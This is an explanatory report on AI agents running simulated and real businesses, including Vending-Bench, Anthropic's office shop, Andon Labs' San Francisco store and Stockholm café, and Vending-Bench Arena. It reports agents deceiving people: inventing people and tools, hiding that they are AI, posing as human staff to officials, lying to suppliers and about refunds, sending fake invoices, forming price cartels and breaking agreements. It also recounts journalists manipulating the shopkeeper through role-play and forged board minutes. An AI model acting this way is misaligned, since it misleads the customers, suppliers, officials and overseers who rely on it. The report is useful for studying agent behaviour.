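| GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3 $35; 4.5 $3,887; 4.6 $9,047; 4.7 $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6 $8,018; 4.7 $10,937; 4.8 much lower; 5 $11,182; 5.5 $9,235 |
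| Claude Fable | 5 well below Opus 4.7; 5.1 $5,422; 5.2 $9,628 |

OpenAI and xAI did better with each model shown, while Anthropic's results rose and fell. Opus 5.5 averaged $1,947 less than Opus 5 over six runs, but its score is within the margin of error for Opus 5, so the difference may be chance. The records of the runs do, however, show what went wrong between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, when the score also fell.

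Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 28 May, reports that the new model did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and failed in ways the company associates with far weaker ones. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". The agent starts with $500, so it must have earned most of that money during the run. One such loss lowers a five-run average score by about $1,800. A single payment like this could also account for much of the thirtyfold difference, so the ratio may exaggerate how susceptible the model was to fraud in a typical run.

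Opus 4.8 also bargained badly with honest suppliers, accepting about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated. If an agent sells a can for $2.50, its profit is $1.70 when it pays $0.80 for the can but only $0.90 when it pays $1.60, so at the higher price it has to sell nearly twice as many cans to earn the same amount. Opus 4.8 could hardly sell that many more, because it often left its machine mostly empty.

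Meanwhile, it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitals, such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". The better note-taking tools in Vending-Bench 2 evidently did not guarantee better memory. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similarly written daily summaries that it never read.

Scruples are unlikely to explain much of the fall, although the company's post describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved than its immediate predecessors. Behaving well did not require paying a fraudster or leaving a machine empty, and GPT-6 Astra later took the record without ever lying, by Andon Labs' account.

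### Too much reasoning, too little memory

Developers can usually set how much a model reasons before it acts. Andon Labs had run Opus 4.8 at the highest setting, "Max", and the poor result surprised the company, so it tried others. Opus 4.8 did much better at "High", a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. One would ordinarily expect a model to make better decisions when it reasons for longer.

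Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning crowds out the agent's memory. Reasoning takes up space in the context window, so an agent that reasons at length goes through more compactions and may lose more details. The company checked the link between reasoning and compactions. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at High and went through more than twice as many compactions.

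An example with invented figures shows how the two numbers fit together. The web summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens. Suppose that at High each step adds 600 tokens of emails, sales figures and commands, and 400 tokens of reasoning. The window fills after 69 steps. At Max, the reasoning grows to 2,000 tokens and each step adds 2,600, so the window fills after about 26 steps. If the number of steps and the other text stay the same, then

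compactions at Max / compactions at High = 1 + 4f

where f is the share of the window's contents that consists of reasoning at High. In the example f is 0.4, and the agent compacts 2.6 times as often. For the number of compactions to more than double, reasoning has to make up over a quarter of what fills the window at High.

The hypothesis would explain some of the odd behaviour. An agent that no longer remembers keeping a file called "biz_state" may well start another called "BUSINESS_STATE". If it has lost the details of an earlier quote, it has less to bargain with, and it may trust a supplier it had reason to avoid.

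But more frequent compaction can't account for the whole fall. Opus 4.8 at High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max but still earned less. Something other than the amount of reasoning must explain the remaining gap, perhaps a difference in how well the two models judge suppliers.

Long reasoning could also lower the score in a simpler way, by adding to the agent's expenses. According to the same web summary, the agent's instructions set a charge of $100 per million output tokens. Suppose the simulator deducts this charge from the agent's balance and counts reasoning as output. An agent that wrote, for example, 5 million tokens of reasoning at High and 25 million at Max would then end the year $2,000 poorer at Max, even if it made the same decisions. The actual token counts may be quite different, but a comparison of the two settings needs to allow for the cost.

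Results from other models are mixed. In the first version of the simulation, a larger context window did not help GPT-4o mini. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 9 June, reports that Fable 5's results fell in roughly the same range at every effort setting, and all were well below Opus 4.7's.

A more direct test would keep Opus 4.8 at Max and enlarge its context window until it compacted no more often than at High. If its balance recovered, memory would be the likely cause; otherwise, the cause would more likely be the reasoning itself or its cost. The present evidence supports the hypothesis as a partial explanation for one model, and it shows that a single setting can change a score a great deal.

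### The Fable models

In the same post, Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 set a record on Blueprint-Bench, which the company lists among its robotics tests, so the model was not weak in general. Its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged only $5,422 in September 2026, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had earned ten months earlier. Fable 5.2 then reached $9,628, which would have placed fourth on the late-September leaderboard but ranked only twelfth by mid-November.

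新智元 reports Andon Labs' explanation for the disappointing result. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. It also haggled weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had a poor memory. Similar weaknesses in haggling and memory held back Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.2 also suspected, with good reason, that it was in a test. It recalled from the original Vending-Bench paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, treated customer complaints as test questions and suspected that its trading partners were not real. It was partly right, because Andon Labs did plan problems like these.

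This suspicion may have made the model too cautious. A buyer who expects to be cheated has reason to keep each order small, but then misses out on bulk discounts. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to reluctance to take risks. That seems sensible, since suspicion alone would not make a model worse at remembering things.

The paper has been public since February 2025, so other recent models may also have learned about the simulation from it during training. This could explain some of the rise in scores, since a model that already has information about how demand works has an advantage over one that must discover it from sales. Fable 5.2 evidently gained little from the paper, and it is hard to tell from the record holders' balances alone whether they gained more.

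### What a good player could earn

A score in dollars has no obvious maximum. To give a sense of how much room was left for improvement, Andon Labs calculated what a "good" strategy could earn and arrived at $206 a day for 302 days. The sum is simple:

$206 × 302 = $62,212

Adding the $500 starting balance gives $62,712, or roughly $63,000. The calculation includes no earnings from the other 63 days of the year, presumably because the player needs time to find suppliers and learn what sells. The company believed models had become better at staying coherent but still lacked the analytical skills for a top score.

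By this standard, Gemini 3 Pro's record was about 9% of a good result, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is about 26%. Carbon gained an average of $44 a day over the year. Even if it had earned all its money in 302 days, its average would have been $53 a day, about a quarter of the assumed rate.

Making a profit of $206 a day would be difficult. In the first version of the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold about 15 items a day on average. At that pace, a player would need a profit of more than $13 on each item, several times the usual price of a canned drink. With a profit of $2 per item, the player would have to sell 103 items a day, about seven times as many as Sonnet did. The estimate is therefore realistic only if a good player can sell much more expensive goods, far more items, or both. Sales in the second version may differ from those in the first, but keeping a machine full of ordinary soda and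 crisps would probably not be enough.

Assuming a steady income for 302 days is also generous, because the simulation includes late deliveries, bankrupt suppliers and refund demands. If the player lost a tenth of the trading days to these problems and made half the assumed daily profit, the final balance would be about $28,500, and Gemini 4 Carbon would already have earned more than half of that. The $63,000 estimate could also be too low, because a player might find a more profitable product or persuade suppliers to charge less than assumed.

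Epoch AI describes the estimate as what a strong human strategy could reach, and concludes that even the top models capture "only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". That wording makes the estimate sound like a measured result, but it is a calculation about a hypothetical player. The beginner who tried the original simulation gained about $5 a day, one-fortieth of the assumed rate, but a beginner's result doesn't measure skilled play either. A few experienced shopkeepers playing the full year would provide a proper human baseline.

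## What happened when agents ran real shops

Customers in a real shop think up their own tricks, unlike the dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, and they keep whatever they talk the agent into giving them. Anthropic's office shop lost money at first and later made some. The shop and the café that Andon Labs opened in 2026 have to pay rent and wages, and both have lost money.

### The first office shop

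Anthropic's first AI shopkeeper was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company nicknamed Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Claudius made the business decisions, and people from Andon Labs stocked it.

Anthropic reports that the agent was good at finding products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. When another employee suggested taking orders in advance, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service for them. It also refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances.

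It was much worse at selling. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. The agent could have made $85, but it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the neighboring staff fridge had the same drink for free.

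Discounts caused steadier losses. Employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and many others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although by one employee's count they made up 99% of its customers. If an item costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, a 25% discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When the employee questioned the policy, the agent called this an excellent point and eventually announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

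Other losses had less to do with haggling. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from the metal cubes, which the agent sold at a loss because it quoted prices without first finding out what they cost.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire such an agent to run an office vending business. But it thought better instructions, better tools and more capable models could fix most of the failures, and it considered AI middle managers plausible.

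#### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

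The agent then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. It gave this explanation to puzzled employees and went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The agent's instructions falsely described its messages as email, when they went through Slack, an office chat service. The emails to security resemble the simulated shopkeeper's letter to the FBI, as both agents reported a problem of their own making to the authorities. The office agent recovered faster, but only by inventing an excuse that happened to fit the date, and it never found the original mistake.

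### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

Agents in other offices behaved in much the same way. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the company's seven machines had used six models and sold more than $14,000 worth of goods by August 2025. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff intervened regularly.

In the worst case, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 held a happy hour and offered $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked to buy this deal 1,000 times. The agent misunderstood and offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but after he corrected its arithmetic, it agreed to give him $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 left. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

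The credit deal presumably lost far less than the $49,000 that Andon Labs describes as a direct loss, because store credit costs a shop nothing until someone spends it and the agent ended up cancelling happy-hour orders. When a customer asked whether the happy hour was affordable, the agent calculated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000, and it asked Andon Labs for guidance before cancelling. The agent could do this calculation when prompted, but had not done it before making the offer.

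The scaffold was at fault in another case. Several people created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only names, so it had almost no way to tell the fake profile from the real one, and a better model might have made the same mistake. No order went out, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

The agents also made things up. One based on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when the company's co-founder questioned this, the agent gave a name and technical details for the tool. Another, based on the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team and then names for its four members. Its reasoning shows that it knew it had no real names to give. Andon Labs found that practically all the deception it saw involved an agent making something up to please a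 customer.

### What Anthropic changed in the second phase

Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 for the second phase, which it reported in December 2025. It did not train either model for shopkeeping, but it rebuilt much of the scaffold, and most changes correspond to a particular failure in the first phase.

The agent received customer relationship management software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Sonnet 3.7 had used general notes, and Anthropic had named memory as one of that model's main difficulties.

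The stock system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, so the agent could avoid selling at a loss without relying on memory or research.

Anthropic also required the agent to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic ranks this among the most effective changes and compares it to office bureaucracy, where checklists keep new employees from repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

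Other tools let the agent browse the web, set reminders and collect payment before it placed an order. It couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve each purchase.

A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Many of its products made a profit, including some kinds of tungsten cube. The cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to pay someone else to engrave them.

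#### The manager

The most ambitious addition was another agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets for the shopkeeper and ruled on the shopkeeper's requests to give customers special treatment. Anthropic hoped this would make the shopkeeper less generous.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager still approved most requests for leniency, refusing more than a hundred and granting about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

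Counting discounts can therefore be a misleading way to measure what discounts and refunds together cost the shop. Suppose that before the change the shop gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, costing $300 in total. Afterwards it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same size, costing $340. The shop gives 80% fewer discounts but loses $40 more. The real amounts may have been quite different, but Anthropic itself suspects that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive.

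The manager also made a mistake in reporting the shop's progress. In one message, it gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the target as $15,000, but understated the gap by about $64. Before Anthropic tightened their instructions, the manager and the shopkeeper spent hours on some nights talking about "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so neither was well placed to catch the other's mistakes.

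#### How much credit the new models deserve

As the second phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business grew from one machine to several. Anthropic says the agent became much better at honest, everyday trade. Sonnet 4.5 is probably a better shopkeeper than Sonnet 3.7, but the profits alone can't establish this.

Too much changed between the two phases to tell what caused the difference in results. The second phase brought new models, instructions and tools, a manager, a merchandise agent, new locations and different products. Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout and acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases. The employees who were the shop's customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing.

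Some of the improvement clearly comes from the scaffold. Displaying costs and requiring research address the two causes of the disastrous cube sales, and an older model might have benefited from both. To measure the model's contribution, Anthropic would have to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, for similar customers. It has not published such a comparison, so the difference between the phases reflects the combined effect of the new model and scaffold.

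### Onions and a false chief executive

The agents got better at everyday trade but did not become much harder to fool. An engineer asked the shopkeeper to agree, months ahead, on a price for onions to be bought in January. The manager was enthusiastic and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions himself. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay him the difference, and if they cost less, he would pay the shop.

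At $0.80 a pound, for instance, the shop would have owed $60 for onions it had never handled. Such a contract is a bet on the price of onions, and US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. The agents noticed no problem until another employee told them about the law. The manager then cancelled the deal and apologised. Few human shopkeepers would know about the Onion Futures Act either, but a cautious one might have asked what a snack shop stood to gain from the contract.

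When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment. It then tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone.

The manager nearly lost its job during a staff vote on its name. An employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and the shopkeeper believed this. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". The shopkeeper confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir had won the post. Anthropic's staff had to restore the planned manager.

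### Trained to please

Anthropic believes many of the failures in both phases happened because its models are trained to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs reached a similar conclusion about its other machines, whose agents gave discounts even when instructed not to.

Several observations support this. The mistakes usually favoured whichever customer the agent was talking to. Agents based on OpenAI's models also invented things to satisfy people, so the habit is not unique to Claude. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped it balance its priorities, which suggests that it understood the goal but gave it too little weight during a friendly conversation.

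But a wish to please can't explain everything. When a customer offered $100 for Irn-Bru, a helpful agent and a greedy one should both have accepted. Inventing a Venmo account helped nobody. The agent that believed in an uncounted vote was gullible rather than kind, although a model trained to cooperate with users may be slower to doubt them. Poor memory and a failure to check facts explain these cases better. Helpfulness most convincingly explains the soft bargaining, though whether the models could bargain more skillfully under other instructions is a separate question.

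### A newsroom tries to break the shop

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had lost interest in tricking the shopkeeper, so the company invited outsiders to try. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (2025) describes three weeks of the experiment in the Journal's newsroom. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors. The technology columnist Joanna Stern received the stock, filled the shelves and recorded the inventory.

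The first version used Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve its purchases. With only a few people in the chat, the agent was strict and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded the agent over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a two-hour event where everything would be free. When a colleague cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging altogether, it cut every price to zero.

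Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop started with $1,000 and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, which may be why the headline mentions only hundreds of dollars. Under the first version's rules, Stern would presumably have approved the order, so a human also had some part in the loss.

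#### The boardroom coup

After a week, Anthropic installed the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 as the shopkeeper and Seymour Cash as the manager. This version could place orders of up to $80 without approval. The manager ended the free offers, and for a while the shopkeeper refused special orders and price cuts.

Long then produced a forged document stating that the shop was a public-benefit company whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added minutes of an imaginary board meeting that suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. The shopkeeper wrote to the manager that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like attempted fraud. The manager told it to accept nothing until a named board member had confirmed the meeting. But after the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was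 free again.

The newsroom trial is closer to a fair comparison than the two phases at Anthropic, because both versions faced many of the same people in the same place. But the model, the manager and the spending rules all changed together, and the journalists had had practice by the second week. Sonnet 4.5 showed some progress by recognising a forgery, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had obeyed an invented rule. Recognising the forgery did not save the shop, much as the models in the car negotiations gained nothing from knowing what the other side wanted.

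Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the shopkeeper may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. This fits the 140-message campaign fairly well but is a weaker explanation for the coup, since the agents had already worked out that the document was suspect and what evidence would settle the question. A simple rule in the checkout software against prices of zero would have stopped both giveaways, at least in that form, whatever the agents believed.

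Logan Graham of Anthropic told the newspaper that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. Seventy journalists competing to outwit the agent running a shop are not typical customers, but anyone who puts an agent in charge of a business open to the public has to expect a few people like them.

### Andon Market

By June 2026, Petersson of Andon Labs was much more positive about the office machine. He told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it became a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. He gave no profit figures, and the office customers were already losing interest in tricking the agent by the end of the second phase.

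Andon Labs had meanwhile moved on to a full-sized shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026, according to the news site Observer. It found contractors to fit out the shop, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

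Luna did not always tell candidates that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this would confuse people and probably put off good applicants. Luna kept quiet to benefit the business, whereas the agents in the 2025 machines had mostly deceived people to please customers, at the shop's expense.

#### Sales and losses

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted the shop would turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In the spring, Luna estimated running costs of about $14,300 a month and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300.

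The loss could be larger if the cost estimate covers only bills such as rent and wages. If the estimate also includes stock, the shop would break even at monthly sales of $14,300, about twice its actual revenue. If it excludes stock, and stock costs half the selling price, only half of each sale is left to pay the bills, so the shop would need monthly sales of $28,600, about four times its actual revenue.

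By September, the shop had $60,000 of its original $100,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Its cash had fallen by about $8,000 a month since the opening, close to the upper end of Luna's estimate. At that rate, the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends. Some of the $40,000 may have gone on fitting out the shop or on unsold stock, so the drop in cash is only a rough measure of the loss. SFGate also reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

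The shop's sales may overstate Luna's skill at running it. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, acknowledges that some customers came out of curiosity about AI and that this interest could not sustain a three-year lease. The SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. It stocked board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and customers had to order through a telephone receiver. When the reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that it did not sell lollipops.

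#### Who actually runs the shop

Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview Slashdot also quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Even so, he called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

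In August, Luna dismissed an employee for being late, leaving the shop unattended, and charging snacks to the store's card. SFGate reports that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, although Petersson had told Fortune in June that agents were running real businesses without any human decision-maker. The shop's workers and visitors describe something more like a shared job, in which Luna handles the buying and paperwork while people provide common sense.

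### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of just over $21,000. It worked out from the lease which permits and approvals it needed, rejected applicants without enough experience of speciality coffee, and hired two baristas, whom it managed over Slack.

The café took 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona had shown some enterprise. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they account for 27% of it. The coffee deal is less profitable than it looks, because the café was paid upfront but still had to make 300 coffees, for which it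 received about $3.17 each.

Mona was much worse at the daily routine. It missed the main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to use an expensive grocery service instead. One of these emergency deliveries came at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Mona also placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

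It also understood the kitchen poorly. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to the company's account, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

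Mona also posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to city officials. It did this when applying for an alcohol licence because it thought officials would give a human priority. As in Luna's job interviews, the deception was meant to help the business. Two cases with different models are too few to show a trend, but they show that an agent in a real business may mislead people for reasons other than eagerness to please.

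#### Revenue, cash and loss

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report, puts the café's sales since opening at more than $5,700. By then the budget had fallen by more than $16,000, to less than $5,000. Much of the spending went on one-off costs, so the fall doesn't measure the café's trading loss. PYMNTS lists a $13,000 deposit among the first things Mona had to deal with. If Mona paid this from the budget, it would account for most of the fall, and the café might get it back.

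ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a second-hand summary of Andon Labs' work, gives a later figure of $6,000 for Gemini's losses at the café before a GPT model replaced it.

Comparing the two models' accounts would not show which manages a café better, because Gemini had to open the business and find suppliers, while its successor took over a running café with trained staff. According to ZenML, Andon Labs has been working on this problem by making "digital clones", simulations that start from a copy of a real business at a particular moment. Several models could then face the same late delivery or angry customer. The events after that moment would be simulated, though, so the clones can't fully replace trials with real customers.

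### Starting a business from nothing

Luna and Mona started with premises in good locations, but two trials in late 2026 gave agents only money and a computer and left them to come up with a business.

In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reported on seven agents that each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing. The agent based on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, billing strangers for work it had never done. Altogether the agents sent $12,431 in fake invoices, which the researchers cancelled immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them so heavily that one recipient complained publicly. Other agents hardly tried. Meta's Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours.

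The seven agents spent about $360 on business expenses and $2,800 on model usage fees, so an agent would have needed to earn around $450 on average in three days to cover its costs. Billing strangers for work that was never done didn't show competence at fraud either, because nobody paid.

In December, Andon Labs published a similar trial called *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Models from three developers each started five real businesses, including a same-day funeral programme printer and an overnight translation service. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries, reports that each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money.

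| Developer | Sales | Combined loss | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | $1,013 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Google | 1 | $1,282 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The models rank differently by sales than by profit. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, bringing in $698 according to SnipVote. Adding its losses to that revenue gives costs of $1,711, so it took in about 41 cents for every dollar it spent. The funeral business lost $503 on two sales, half of Claude's combined loss. OpenAI's model sold nothing but lost the least because it spent so little. No model made a profit, so leaving the $1,000 unspent would have produced a better financial result than any strategy in the trial.

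New businesses often lose money in their first three days, when they have set-up costs and no reputation, so the trial can't show whether any of the fifteen would have succeeded given more time. It does show that the vending simulations leave out an important task, finding customers. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 in Andon Labs' simulated year, where the machine already stands on a busy street and customers arrive every day. The OpenAI model in MMM-Bench, which SnipVote identifies as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, found no customers for any of its five businesses.

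## Lying, price-fixing and broken agreements between competing agents

MMM-Bench tested whether agents could find customers, whereas Vending-Bench Arena supplies the customers and has several agents compete for them. Each agent runs its own vending machine on a San Francisco street popular with tourists for a simulated year. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one individually.

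The agents know that their rivals are AI systems, but they can't tell which model runs which machine because they see only human pseudonyms, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article by the news site RuntimeWire. They can report each other to a management address, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes this channel as toothless. Every complaint gets the same automated reply, that management may or may not act on it, and management never does. An agreement between sellers therefore lasts only as long as each chooses to keep it.

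### Why a price floor tempts sellers to cheat

Sellers who agree on a price floor promise not to charge less than a certain amount. In one game in July 2026, the floor was $2.15 for a bottle that cost the sellers $1.50. The table below illustrates the temptation to undercut that floor, using the daily profits of two hypothetical sellers who share a market of 40 bottles a day. Andon Labs reports that customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so the example assumes that the cheaper seller gets all the sales and that sellers with equal prices split them evenly.

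| | B charges $2.15 | B charges $2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2.15 | A $13.00, B $13.00 | A $0, B $25.60 |
| A charges $2.14 | A $25.60, B $0 | A $12.80, B $12.80 |

A and B each earn more that day by charging $2.14, whatever the other does. If both cut their prices by a cent, they lose very little, but then each has a reason to try $2.13. By the time they reach $1.80, each earns only $6 a day.

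A simulated year gives the sellers time to retaliate. Suppose A undercuts first and makes an extra $12.60 that day. If B only matches the new price, A earns 20 cents a day less than it would have under the agreement, so it stays ahead for 63 days. If B drops to $1.80 and A has to follow, A earns $7 a day less, which wipes out its gain within two days. A price floor is likely to last only if the sellers expect cheating to start a serious price war.

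### The $2.15 floor

The sellers in the July game were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed the price floor, arguing that all three would profit from it. Once the others agreed, Sol immediately broke the agreement by cutting its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to management about Opus 5 and demanded that it be fined or disqualified.

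Sol persuaded its rivals to hold their prices and then took their customers. To do this, it had to predict that they would keep their word for at least a day. We can't tell from the moves alone whether Sol meant to cheat from the start or saw the chance after the others agreed, though the sequence looks planned. Sol gained little because Opus 5 matched its price so quickly. This was the mild kind of response, which would leave the cheat ahead for two months in the two-seller example. The complaint to management had no effect.

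### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a market-wide cartel. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism adds that Opus 4.6 steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup.

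It also deceived suppliers and customers. It obtained a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it had ordered from the supplier's competitors. It also lied about paying refunds. Andon Labs also found deceptive and power-seeking conduct in the next model, Opus 4.7, and in Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

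GPT-5.5 showed in April that a model could win without any of this. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that it beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in the result. But he was citing Andon Labs, which later posted that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude and that the prices it cited to suppliers were real.

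Opus 4.8, released in May, still joined cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found no other deception in its runs. In one game it agreed to collude, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that the arrangement had held perfectly. When another seller cut prices, Opus 4.8 warned that a price war would ruin that seller first, because it and its partner had larger reserves. Sellers need this kind of threat to maintain a price floor. Opus 4.8 was worse at responding to lost sales. It priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, describing this as "premium positioning".

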